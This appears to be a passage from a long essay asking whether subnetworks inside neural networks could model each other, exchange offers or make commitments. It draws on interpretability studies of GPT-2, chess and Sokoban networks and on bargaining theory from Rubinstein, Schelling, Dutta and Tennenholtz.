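Weights store a model of Ben if running them produces an estimate of how he would respond. But a habit may store only the best demand, which can be the same for very different Bens. Suppose one Ben accepts only offers of 40 or more, while another also accepts offers from 20 to 39 half the time. Ana's best demand is 60 with both. (With the second Ben, asking for 80 would gain her 50 half the time, or 25 on average, while asking for 60 gains her a certain 30.) Her habit is the same in both cases, so it can't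 be used to tell how Ben would respond to an offer of 20.

A sufficiently detailed habit could still give the right demand in every situation that came up in training. In those situations, Ana would behave just as she would if she had a model of Ben. With a model, she would have an internal estimate of Ben that an experimenter could change, while a habit would produce the demand without any estimate.

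If every fitted weight counted as a model, the condition would also exclude almost nothing. Training adjusts all of a network's weights together, so nearly every unit would have a model of nearly every other. The paper wasps would have models of one another by the same standard.

### What the order of the layers allows

Because the layers run in order, an earlier part can anticipate a later one only through its weights. It might simply produce signals that worked well in training, or it might roughly simulate what the later layers would do with each of several signals. A forward pass could include such a simulation, but the network would have to do some of the later layers' computation twice.

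This order makes a model of the other party most useful where it is hardest to build. The later part can read the earlier part's output, but predicting how the earlier part would respond to an offer is pointless because it has already finished. The earlier part could use a prediction to choose its signal, but it has no output from the later part to base one on. Two parts in the same layer can't read each other's output, so each would have to infer the other's response from their common input, much as people do in virtual bargaining.

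In the best-measured interactions inside language models, later parts respond to earlier ones. These interactions are therefore likely to show one part reading another's output, but unlikely to show it using a model of the other part.

### A head that suppresses copying

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains most of what one attention head near the end of GPT-2 small does. After the words "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" again, because it is already in the text. The head responds to this prediction by attending back to "love" and lowering its logit, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

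The head's weights fit this description for most of the model's vocabulary. For 95.72 percent of tokens, the weights make the head attend most strongly to a token when the model predicts that same token. For 84.70 percent, the token is among the ten whose logits the head lowers most when it attends to that token. When the researchers removed everything the head does except copy suppression and ran the model on ordinary web text, the remaining behavior accounted for 76.9 percent of the head's effect on the model's predictions. They could not say exactly when the head acts or how strongly.

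This is a clear case of reading, because the head's output depends on what earlier layers have predicted in this pass. The head needs the high score for "love", but not information about how the layers that produced that score would have responded to anything else.

A second head of the same kind sits one layer later. Once the first has lowered a word's score, the second has less to suppress, and if the first is missing, the second often suppresses the word more. The first head can't respond to the second in this way, so any adjustment for the second must already be in the first head's weights.

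### Layers that repair the damage

Removing part of a language model often does less harm than expected, because later parts make up for some of the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a model with 7 billion parameters in *The Hydra Effect*. On 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, they replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. A later attention layer often then contributed more to the correct answer, and later MLP layers, which had been lowering the answer's score (its logit), lowered it less. For middle layers, the two effects together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

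The later layer may seem to represent what the earlier one was supposed to do, and to take over when it fails. McGrath and colleagues give a simple formula that shows how little this requires. Let $u$ be the input and $x$ the earlier part's output, which normally equals $u$. The later part adds $f(x,u)$, so the final output is

$$y = x + f(x,u), \qquad f(x,u)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } x=u\\ u & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

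If the earlier output is set to 0, the later part adds $u$ and the result is unchanged. The rule compares the actual output with the one the input calls for. It doesn't predict what the earlier part would do if it received a different message, just as a backup generator starts when the voltage drops without needing a model of the power station.

McGrath and colleagues found the repair puzzling, since it protects the model against damage that never occurs in normal use. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied it by replacing the output of single attention heads in several models, mostly on a million tokens of ordinary training text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, the repair is 0.3. They found repair for many later heads, but the amount ranged from very little on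 some tokens to more than the head's original contribution on others.

Some of the repair comes from a step that doesn't respond to any particular part. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Replacing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the change in size scales everything else up by 2 percent. The logit then falls to 1.02 × 9.5, or 9.69, so the loss is 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other part has changed its behavior. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this may explain up to about 30 percent of the repair. They first assumed that models repair themselves intentionally, but came to suspect that many cases are side effects of the intervention.

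Other repair does involve one part reading another's output. If an early head adds 1 to a logit and a later unit responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda also suggest that several heads may be able to do the same task. An early part of the network would write a signal that the task needs doing, and the first capable head would do it and mark it as done through its output. If that head were missing, the signal would still be there for a later one. McDougall and colleagues similarly found that, in sentences where GPT-2 has to supply a name, backup heads attend less to a name when earlier heads are already copying it.

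One of Rushing and Nanda's experiments makes it seem especially unlikely that a head models the other party. They multiplied a head's output by three and added it to the head's own input. One head in GPT-2 Medium then contributed less, as though another part had already supplied that output. A head that responds this way to its own output is probably responding to what is in the residual stream, whichever part put it there.

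### Layers that undo each other's work

Most of these experiments removed something from the model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a related effect in undisturbed passes. They measured how closely the contributions of different layers align, from 1 (the same direction) to −1 (opposite directions). In five of seven model families, many layers partly reversed the contribution of the layer just before. These neighboring layers averaged about −0.2, and some pairs went as low as −0.4. Layers further apart did not usually oppose each other.

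Both simpler kinds of sensitivity are present here. The effect comes from training, since OLMo 7B showed no consistent sign of it after 5 percent of its training but did after 21 percent. The next layer also responds to what the earlier one does in the current pass. When the researchers scaled the earlier layer's contribution from zero to double its normal size, the next layer counteracted it more strongly, roughly in proportion. When they removed the contribution altogether, the next layer sometimes added part of it back.

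The correction almost completely reverses some directions and strengthens others. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit. For the last part of "1,808,202", one layer might add "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might use the rest of the number to remove the first two. They did not test this idea directly.

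Describing layers with negotiation terms such as "propose" and "reject" doesn't show that either layer models the other. A teacher can cross out a wrong answer without predicting what the student would have written if the question had been different. A model of the other party would have to be in the proposing layer, as an estimate of which features the next layer would remove. Changing that estimate would also have to change what the layer proposes.

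### A chess network and its opponent

There is better evidence that a single pass can represent another agent's reply, but that agent is outside the network. Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that normally searches through many lines of play. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies its policy network without the search. In one pass through 15 layers, the network turns a position into a probability for every legal move. It processes each of the 64 squares much as a language model processes a word.

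They selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a much smaller one does not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of the rook move.

To test whether the network uses the later move, they made a small change to each position that spoiled the solution. They then copied the activations for one square from the changed position into a pass on the original. When they did this in layer 10 for the square where the third move would land (h4 in the example), the log-odds of the correct first move fell by an average of 1.88, enough to turn a probability of 50 percent into 13 percent. Excluding the first move's square and the changed square, the largest effect from any other square in each puzzle averaged 0.55 across puzzles. A simple readout of the activations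 also identified the third move's square 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for an untrained copy of the network.

However, the third move is the player's own. The square of the second move, the opponent's reply, was not as important. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may have been too obvious to matter, since they kept only puzzles where the smaller network also gave it a high probability. Or hiding the opponent's best reply may not make the first move look any worse. The first move and the reply also landed on the same square in 83 percent of the puzzles, usually because the opponent captured a sacrificed piece.

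Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, separated out the puzzles in which the moves land on different squares. The network had some information about moves as far ahead as the seventh, counting both players' moves, though the signal for the seventh was weak. Simple readouts identified the opponent's replies with high accuracy. But changing the activations on a reply's own square had no significant direct effect in any group of puzzles, so it is unclear how much the network's choice of move depends on its information about the replies.

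Cruz also looked at 609 puzzles where the network was split between two first moves, each with its own likely reply and follow-up. Interfering with the follow-up in one line often shifted the network toward the other line's first move. This is close to comparing two offers by what would happen after each. Cruz adds that sophisticated pattern matching could still explain the results.

A party's model of the other party also has to affect what it does, and look-ahead does not always determine Leela's move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests on what it calls forgotten puzzles, to see whether look-ahead fails on them or works but is overridden. Its subtitle, *Learned Priors Override Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, favors the second explanation.

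The chess results make it likely that one pass is long enough to take account of a move, a reply and a follow-up, so lack of depth is a weak reason to deny that one part of a network could model another. But a network's model of an outside opponent is not evidence that any part of the network models another part. Similarly, a husband and wife may both know exactly how low a car dealer will go without being able to predict what the other will agree to spend.

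Leela's training strongly favored representing the opponent, because a move chosen without considering the reply often loses. Training would favor having one part of the network represent another only if this improved Leela's moves, and it may be easier to adjust both parts until they work well together. The opponent's options are visible on the board, but a part's response to a signal depends on weights that are not in the input. The researchers tested the whole network's choice of move, and did not find a part that predicts the opponent on its own behalf, or one that predicts a rival part.

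### Private models and shared ones

Shard theorists have disagreed about whether shards have models of their own. After Pope and Turner wrote that shards are not full subagents, a reader asked whether this was true even of a complicated shard with a long planning horizon, such as one for making money on the stock market. One of them guessed that even the most advanced shards lack private world models they could consult in relative isolation from the rest. He didn't want readers to imagine little people inside the head, but he said he knew relatively little about how advanced shards would work.

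Kaj Sotala, who writes about psychology and AI, thought shards might well have different models. People who are upset remember unhappy events more easily, so different emotional states seem to bring up different memories as well as different shards. He drew on a proposal by the neuroscientists Shadlen and Shohamy about how someone chooses between options such as an apple and a chocolate bar. In their proposal, memories, such as how each tasted, supply evidence about each option's value. These memories are in physically separate networks, which have to take turns because there are only a few routes to the cells that add up the evidence.

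On this view, separate memories would be separate miniature world models. A memory that licking the juice tasted sweet is one such model, and is also a shard or an important part of a shard. A child's memories of adults teaching it to say "thank you" form another model, which contains nothing about how juice tastes.

Sotala's argument helps explain how two parts could have different information, and so how one could be wrong about the other. But the models in his example are about juice and manners, and the juice memory contains no prediction of what the "thank you" memory would do if the juice shard pushed harder or settled for less. Even if he is right, a shard could have a private model of the world without a model of any other shard.

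If the guess about private models is right, parts of the network could still use a shared model of the other party. Similarly, two companies can buy the same market forecast and use it to bargain against each other. Whether a shared model serves this purpose depends on how each part uses its prediction.

The baby's three plans show the difference. Going to the juice is worth 0.60 to the juice side and 0.05 to the adult side, and carrying the juice to the adult is worth 0.35 to each. Suppose the adult side accepts any plan worth at least 0.30 to it, and a shared model correctly estimates this minimum. The juice side uses this estimate to choose a plan, so it proposes carrying the juice to the adult. If an experimenter changes the estimate to 0.04, the juice side instead proposes going straight to the juice.

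If the adult side's real minimum is still 0.30 after the change, it refuses, and the baby gets neither the juice nor the company. In that case, the juice side was using the estimate as a prediction about the adult side to decide what to offer. But if the adult side takes its own minimum from the same activation, the change lowers that minimum too, and it accepts. Both sides were then using a single figure, like the arbitrator's, rather than one side predicting the other's minimum.

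## A channel for offers and replies

The juice side can use its prediction of what the adult side would accept only if it can send the adult side an offer. The adult side also needs a way to reply. The parts of a network send each other information all the time, but perhaps little of it qualifies as an offer.

### What makes a signal an offer

When Ana tells Ben "60 for me and 40 for you", she makes him an offer. Her words describe a possible split of the fee, which takes effect only if Ben accepts it, and he can refuse. If Ana takes 60 units from the cash on the table instead, Ben learns just as much about the split she wants, but she has not offered him anything. She also makes no offer when she mentions that her solo fee has gone up to 50. Ben may well lower his demands, but her remark contains nothing for him to accept.

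The signals in the toy network are more like taking the cash, because the juice unit raises the score for reaching regardless of what the adult unit does.

A slightly larger network could carry a real offer. Suppose its list has two extra places, one for a proposal and one for an answer. In layer one, the juice side writes a code for carrying the juice to the adult in the proposal place. In layer two, the adult side compares the plan's value to it, 0.35, with its minimum of 0.30, and writes a 1 in the answer place. In layer three, a gate reads both places and raises the logit of the proposed plan if the answer is 1, or the logit of waiting if it is 0.

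Here the juice side selects the plan that the adult side evaluates, and it could have selected another, whereas the gate in the earlier example could only pass or block one plan. The exchange takes three layers and no feedback, so offers are possible even with fixed weights and a short pass.

An experimenter could test whether a trained network contains anything like this by interfering with each step. Changing the code should change the plan that goes ahead. Forcing the answer to 0 should stop the plan, even with the proposal still in place. Raising the adult side's minimum above 0.35 should turn the answer from 1 to 0. If a signal acts directly on the logits, changing it may also change the plan, but there will be no answer or minimum to change.

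### The residual stream as a channel

In a transformer, one layer can send information to another only through the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix of weights, and writes to it by adding a result. Because the stream only adds, researchers can multiply one layer's output weights by a later layer's input weights to see how strongly the later layer reads what the earlier one wrote, even with many layers between them. Elhage and colleagues call these products "virtual weights".

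In a large model, the residual stream can have tens of thousands of dimensions, while a single attention head often works with only 64 or 128. Two pairs of heads can therefore communicate through different parts of the stream without affecting each other. Anything a layer writes stays in the stream until a later layer removes it.

Space in the stream is still scarce because so many units share it. One MLP block typically has four times as many units as the stream has dimensions, so by the middle of a 50-layer model, about 100 units per dimension have already written to the stream and another 100 per dimension have yet to read from it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some units and heads free up space by reading a piece of information and writing its negative.

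This kind of deletion would count as a refusal, rather than just resemble one, only if it depended on what the plan was worth to the part doing the deleting. The same condition applies to the acceptance signal in the gate.

Virtual weights can show that two parts of a network are connected, but not what the connection carries. Similarly, an engineer who measured the capacity of a telephone line between two companies could not tell whether the callers were making offers or complaints. To find out whether the parts exchange offers, researchers need a way to read the messages.

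### A shared workspace

The most ambitious attempt to read them so far is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary, Gurnee and colleagues looked for a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce it, either immediately or later. They did this by measuring how small changes at each layer affect the final output, averaged over a thousand prompts. At any point in a text, they could then list the words the model was most disposed to produce, including many it never produced.

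Many parts of the model use this information. Given the phrase "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model had "spider" among these words before it answered 8. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. They also replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and each answer changed to match. In 192 such swaps of countries, months, animals and numbers, the intended answer ranked first 76 times, or 101 times when they doubled the strength of the swap.

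Gurnee and colleagues compare this set of directions to a global workspace. The term comes from a theory of consciousness in which specialized processes in the brain post information to a shared space that many other processes can read. The model's weights seem to favor this kind of broadcast, since MLP blocks in the middle layers amplify the word directions up to about ten times as strongly as random directions.

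A workspace that many parts can read and write is the most promising channel for offers found so far in a language model, but one experiment suggests that it carries something closer to decisions. The researchers showed the model a history of choices between A and B that ended in A, and told it that the last outcome had made it either happy or sad. The workspace contained words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping these contents between the two versions flipped the model's next choice in both directions. The later layers carried out whichever strategy was in the workspace, whereas a part receiving offers would accept some and reject others.

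Many swaps fail, so some parts may be turning messages down. In questions that require an unstated intermediate step, such as the one about the spider, the swap succeeded 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. But in the tests with countries and other categories, the failures were concentrated where the original word was only weakly present in the workspace. That looks more like a poor connection than a refusal, because a refusal should depend on the message's content.

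In other cases, the message is clearly present but has no effect on part of the model. When the model read a passage in Spanish, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its workspace. The model then reported that the passage was in French, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The part of the model that continues text apparently doesn't rely on the workspace for the language, so its lack of response doesn't count as refusing an offer.

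The workspace also has no visible way to express the terms of an offer. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the workspace's contents as a collection of separate concepts. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. Similarly, "juice", "carry" and "adult" could be a proposal, a prediction or a description of the room. An offer would have to combine a plan with the condition that the other side accepts it. The researchers think the model may well organize the contents in ways their method cannot detect, so the absence of visible terms is only weak evidence that there are none.

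Limited capacity could also make bargaining difficult. About 25 word directions are active at a time, but many of them can belong to one idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only one or two of them were present at any layer. It also had trouble with multi-step arithmetic while representing another concept. Two parts of the network that each had to post a plan and work out its value might interfere with each other. The network may not even have two such parts, since Gurnee and colleagues found no clearly separate processors of the kind the theory describes in the brain.

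### How many turns fit in one pass

Even if a channel carried offers, it would carry them only from earlier layers to later ones. If the juice side is only in layer one and the adult side only in layer two, the adult side can respond to the juice side's offer, but a counteroffer can't reach the juice side. To receive one, the juice side would need components in layer three or later.

The number of turns therefore depends on how often the two sides alternate. Suppose the juice side has components in layers 1, 5 and 9, and the adult side in layers 3 and 7. The juice side can make an offer in layer 1, the adult side can counter in layer 3, and they can continue for four offers in total before the juice side gives a final answer in layer 9. If the juice side instead has layers 1 to 5 and the adult side has layers 6 to 9, the juice side can make only one offer, which the adult side can then answer.

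A network with *L* layers has room for at most *L* − 1 offers, because the last offer needs a later layer for the reply. The limit is 11 for GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, and 95 for GPT-3, which has 96. Counting attention and MLP blocks separately would roughly double these figures, since the two usually run one after the other.

The real number is probably much lower, because these ceilings assume that a side can read an offer, evaluate it and write a counteroffer in a single step. Gurnee and colleagues measured how much depth a simpler sequence takes by giving Claude Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The first intermediate result, 21, reached the top of the workspace about 71 percent of the way through the network. The next, 42, reached it about 8 percent of the network's depth later, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers.

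The workspace extends from about 38 to 92 percent of the network's depth. If a turn of bargaining took as much depth as multiplying 21 by 2 to get 42, six or seven turns would fit. In the factual questions, swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17 percent of the depth, and at that rate only three turns would fit. Both numbers are rough guesses, since evaluating an offer may have little in common with multiplying by 2.

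A longer prompt leaves room for more exchanges in parallel, but none of them can have more turns than an exchange at a single word. Attention moves information between words, but it doesn't send that information back to earlier layers. A head in layer five reads what layers one to four have written at earlier words, and only layer five's own MLP block and the layers above can use the result.

Some heads seem to specialize in moving the contents of the workspace between words. When Gurnee and colleagues switched off the 1 percent of heads that relayed these contents most faithfully, as few as 67 percent of the words at the top of the workspace stayed there, compared with 86 percent when they switched off random heads. These heads obey the same restriction. (A model that writes out its reasoning can bring late results back to layer one, but every word it writes ends one pass and begins another.)

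### The advantage of proposing last

A limit on the number of turns can matter even if the parties never use them all. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two players take turns proposing how to divide something. If one accepts the other's proposal, they divide it that way. A player who refuses makes the next proposal, but the delay reduces the value of what they are dividing.

Ana and Ben have 60 units to divide, because the concert pays 100 and their solo fees add up to 40. Suppose each refusal reduces this surplus to 0.9 of its previous size. If there is time for only one offer and Ana makes it, she can take the whole surplus, since Ben gets nothing extra by refusing. If there is time for two offers, Ben makes the last one. He could refuse Ana's offer and take all that is left, which is 0.9 of the original surplus, so Ana has to offer him that much at the start and keeps only 0.1. With three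 offers, Ana again makes the last one. If Ben refused her first offer, he would keep only 0.1 of the reduced surplus, or 0.09 of the original, so she offers him that much and keeps 0.91.

The same reasoning works for any number of offers. If $s_T$ is the first proposer's share when there is time for $T$ offers, and $d$ is the fraction of the surplus that survives each refusal, then

$$s_T = 1 - d\,s_{T-1}, \qquad s_1 = 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s_T = \frac{1-(-d)^T}{1+d}$$

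| Possible offers | Who proposes last | First proposer's share if *d* = 0.9 | First proposer's share if *d* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First proposer | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | Second proposer | 0.10 | 0 |
| 3 | First proposer | 0.91 | 1 |
| 4 | Second proposer | 0.18 | 0 |
| 11 | First proposer | 0.69 | 1 |
| 12 | Second proposer | 0.38 | 0 |
| No limit | Nobody | 0.53 | Not determined |

If the number of offers is unlimited, the first proposer's share of the surplus is $1/(1+d)$, or about 0.53. As the loss from delay gets smaller, this share approaches one half. With an even split, Ana and Ben would gain 30 each and end up with 60 and 40, as in Nash's solution. If the number of offers is limited and delay causes no loss, the last proposer takes the whole surplus. Ana would get 90 if she made the last offer and only her solo fee of 30 if Ben did.

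Inside a network, delaying agreement may well hurt neither side. Every layer runs whether the two sides agree in layer 3 or layer 30, and the output is ready at the same time. If the layers did carry offers, the side that could make the last offer would set the terms, limited only by what the other side could get without a deal. The outcome would depend on where training had happened to put each side's components rather than on how strongly reinforcement had shaped them.

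In the baby's case, this would eliminate the compromise. Suppose refusing leads to waiting, which is worth nothing to either side. If the juice side proposes last, it proposes going straight to the juice. The adult side accepts because that plan is worth 0.05 to it, which is still more than waiting. If the adult side proposes last, the baby goes to the adult. Neither side needs to offer the compromise of carrying the juice over, which both pooling and Nash's solution select. If waiting were worth, say, 0.30 to the adult side, the juice side would have to offer that compromise.

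This argument needs a lot of assumptions:

- Each side knows what every plan is worth to the other, and how many offers remain.
- Both can reason backward from the last offer, or training has given them weights that produce the same choices.
- A side accepts any plan that is even slightly better for it than no deal, which people in bargaining experiments often refuse to do.
- The side that receives the last offer has a component further on that can refuse it. Otherwise the last part to write simply acts, and no one has bargained.
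- Once a side accepts, the deal stands. Whether anything in a network could make it stand is a question about commitment.

Delay might also make a deal harder to carry out. A network needs some layers to turn a plan into an action, as the maze network's signpost channels suggest, so a deal reached in the final layer would come too late to be acted on. The real deadline would then be earlier, but one side would still be the last able to propose before it. To avoid having a last proposer, the loss from delay would have to grow gradually or the deadline would have to be uncertain.

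When all the assumptions hold, the first offer reflects what would happen after a refusal, so the other side accepts it immediately. An experimenter watching an ordinary pass would see one offer and one acceptance, however many turns the network allowed. To see a counteroffer, they would have to force a refusal partway through.

### Networks that run their layers again

Some networks send information back to earlier layers before they act. The best-studied examples play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which a wrong push can make a level unsolvable. They run their three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that the last layer's output goes back to the first layer at the next tick, giving the network nine layers of computation per move. A part in layer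 one can therefore send a signal to layer three and receive a reply.

The information passed from tick to tick is mainly a plan. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained simple readouts to predict, from the activations at each square, whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction. They then made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 games, which gave it 15 extra ticks per game. Over those ticks, the plan in its activations came closer, on average, to what the agent later did.

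The agent also acts on these plans. In levels with a short route and a long one, the agent normally takes the short one. Bush and colleagues changed the activations to represent the long route instead. When the routes were for the agent, it took the long one and solved the level in 90 to 99 percent of cases, depending on which layer they changed. When the routes were for a box, the success rate was 56 to 81 percent. With random changes of similar size, the success rate averaged no more than 34 percent.

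Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network considers several plans at once or has a mechanism for comparing their value, though they had low confidence in that conclusion. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* later found both. In one level, a box could reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes appeared in the activations during the first move. Where they met, the channels for down and right suppressed each other. Within about two moves, a slight lead for one route grew until it shut off the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

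These signals are more like offers than the toy network's, because each one represents a possible outcome. The recurrence also lets the two routes affect each other's activity. But the outcome doesn't depend on either route accepting an offer. The stronger route wins, and the connections suppress the other's activity, much as in the lamprey. There is also nothing for the routes to bargain over, because both take the same box to the same target.

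The agent can extend this contest by using up moves. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that it sometimes walks in circles before it does anything irreversible, and that its plan changes 60 percent faster while it does so. Six extra steps of thinking at the start raised its success rate by 4.7 percent. The agent loses 0.1 of reward for each step it takes in the game, including when it circles, but loses none for the three ticks within a move. However, the circling spans several forward passes, and only the ticks within a move belong to a single pass.

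Running the same layers again doesn't remove the limit that depth sets. As Gurnee and colleagues point out, an ordinary network can do anything a recurrent one can, as long as it has a layer for every step. Nine different layers could do the work of three layers that run three times. Recurrence helps with bargaining because every part automatically runs again later, so the juice side can receive a counteroffer using its original machinery. In an ordinary network, it can receive one only if training has built more of its machinery in later layers.

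Some language models also run a block of layers repeatedly before they produce each word, including one that Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained in 2025. Running a block of four layers 32 times amounts to 128 layers in a row, and gives any side with components in the block 32 chances to respond.

Looping might also weaken the last proposer's advantage. If the number of loops varies unpredictably, neither side can predict which offer will be the last. Suppose that after each refusal there is a 90 percent chance of another turn and a 10 percent chance that the network produces its output without a deal. That risk affects the sides' choices as much as losing a tenth of the surplus at each refusal would, so the first proposer would get about 0.53 of the surplus instead of all or none of it.

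Extra loops would help two sides bargain only if the loops carried offers, but the Sokoban ticks carry plans that compete on strength. In a looped language model, an experimenter could force a refusal during one loop and check whether the next loop produces a different proposal with better terms for the side that refused.

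## Commitment when the weights are fixed

Winning better terms is worth little if the other side can go back on the deal. A commitment can prevent this. It can also help a bargainer win better terms in the first place, which is the use Schelling emphasized.

### Gaining by giving up options

In one of his examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer can say that he will never pay more than $16,000, but she has no reason to believe him. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, so he would rather walk away. The seller has to take $16,000 or lose the sale, and the buyer gets a better price because he made one of his own options worse.

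This works only if the seller learns of the bet in time. If she doesn't, she may hold out for $19,000, and the sale will fall through. If two people bargain by letter and their offers bind them as soon as they sign, they can commit themselves to incompatible prices before either letter arrives. Someone who can't receive messages may even have an advantage if the other side knows it, because news of a rival commitment can't reach them and change their mind.

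The example suggests three tests for a commitment: the bargainer had an alternative, some act removed it or penalized its use heavily enough to prevent it, and the other party could detect that act. A buyer with only $16,000 in the bank may get the same low price, but he had no alternative to give up. A buyer who could pay more has not bound himself if he merely says that he won't. A buyer who keeps his bet secret has bound himself, but the seller can't respond to a bet she doesn't know about.

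### When backing down is costly

Schelling argued mostly from examples. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) formalizes his argument. Ana and Ben can illustrate the model, again with a surplus of 60 to divide. In each round, both announce a demand at the same time. If the demands fit within the surplus, each gets what they asked for. If not, each can stick to their demand or accept what the other has left them. Accepting carries a penalty that grows with the amount they give up. If both stick, they start again with new demands, and the delay makes any later payoff worth less.

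How firmly Ben is committed depends partly on what Ana demands, and if she asks for too much, he will find it harder to concede. Suppose he demands 25 and his penalty is 1 for each unit he gives up. If Ana demands 40, he can take the remaining 20, incur a penalty of 5 and still gain 15. If she demands 55, backing down would bring him 5 and a penalty of 20, so he sticks to his demand.

Dutta's main result is about what happens when backing down becomes extremely costly for both sides. If they also avoid any plan that both would want to renegotiate, they agree immediately, and only one division is possible. In the simplest version of the model, where penalties are proportional to the amount conceded, the shares $x$ satisfy

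$$\frac{x_{\text{Ana}}}{x_{\text{Ben}}} = \frac{k_{\text{Ana}}}{k_{\text{Ben}}} \times \frac{1-\delta_{\text{Ben}}}{1-\delta_{\text{Ana}}}$$

Here $k$ is the penalty per unit conceded, and $\delta$ is the fraction of a payoff's value that survives one round of delay. If Ana and Ben are equally patient and her penalty is twice his, she gets 40 of the surplus and he gets 20. The bargainer who would suffer more from backing down gets more, although neither of them ever pays the penalty. (With small penalties, such as 2 for her and 1 for him, the model allows her any share from 30 to 45.)

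Dutta mentions several sources for these penalties. Politicians may lose votes if they retreat from a public demand, negotiators may lose their jobs, and almost anyone can lose face. A subnetwork faces no obvious equivalent. A unit loses nothing by producing a weaker signal during a forward pass, and any reward arrives only after the pass has ended.

### Rigidity without an act

A subnetwork might not need a penalty, because its fixed weights already make it completely rigid. The toy network's juice unit adds twice the juice input to the score for reaching, and no signal from the adult unit can make it add less. If being unable to back down gives bargaining power, this unit should have a lot of it.

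It nevertheless fails all three tests. The unit never had an alternative during the pass, because it produces 2 whenever juice is in view. No act made it rigid, because the weight was the same before the pass began. The unit in layer two can't detect the rigidity, because an activation carries only what a part produced, not what else it could have produced. That unit receives a 2, and it would receive the same number if the weight were 1 and the input 2, or if a more flexible unit had produced 2.

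Determinism alone doesn't explain the failure. In the three-layer exchange of offers, the adult side outputs 1 for some proposals and 0 for others, so it has two options in the sense that matters for bargaining, even though its weights determine which one it takes. The juice unit doesn't have that range of responses, and it can't withdraw its signal because it has finished by the time anything else responds.

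A fixed weight could have the same effect as a commitment without being one. Schelling observed that a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate person, so someone who never had a choice can do just as well as someone who gave one up. Similarly, over many passes, training could fit the adult side's weights to the juice side's rigidity, and the adult side would then push only weakly for its own outcome. But the juice side would have made no commitment, just as a vending machine makes none when people don't haggle with it. They know the price won't change, but the machine's owner set that price, as training set the weight.

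A subnetwork could commit itself during a pass only by changing the activations. Suppose one entry in the network's running list serves as a lock. In layer one, the juice side can set the lock to 1. In layer two, the adult side reads the lock and proposes a plan. In layer three, another component of the juice side accepts or rejects the plan. It accepts anything better than waiting if the lock is 0, but only going straight to the juice if the lock is 1. A gate in layer four carries out the plan if it was accepted, and otherwise makes the baby wait.

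With the lock at 0, the adult side makes the last offer, so the baby goes to the adult, as before. With the lock at 1, the adult side proposes going to the juice, since that is worth 0.05 to it and the only alternative, waiting, is worth nothing. The lock passes all three tests and reverses the result. Fixed weights therefore don't rule out commitment within a pass if the network has a part that can be either open or closed to a compromise.

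An experimenter could look for such a lock by changing which components can read it. If only the juice side's later component reads a 1, the adult side should propose going to the adult, the juice side should reject this, and the baby should wait, as with the secret bet. If only the adult side reads a 1, a bluff should work. The studies of maze, chess and Sokoban networks don't report such a lock, but they weren't designed to look for one.

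### Programs that read each other

A result from game theory suggests that fixed parts may not need a lock or any other way to bind themselves while they run. The game is the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, without the booby trap. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1.

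In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) changes the game so that each player submits a computer program that chooses for them. Each program can read the other's code, so a player can submit one that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. The table shows what the first player can get when the second player submits this program.

| First player's program | First player's action | Second player's action | Payoffs (first, second) |
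|---|---|---|---|
| The identical program | Cooperate | Cooperate | 2, 2 |
| Any other program that defects | Defect | Defect | 1, 1 |
| Any other program that cooperates | Cooperate | Defect | 0, 3 |

Each player does best to submit the identical program. Neither can get a payoff of 3 by defecting, because any change to one player's program also changes what the other program does. Such a pair of programs is called a program equilibrium.

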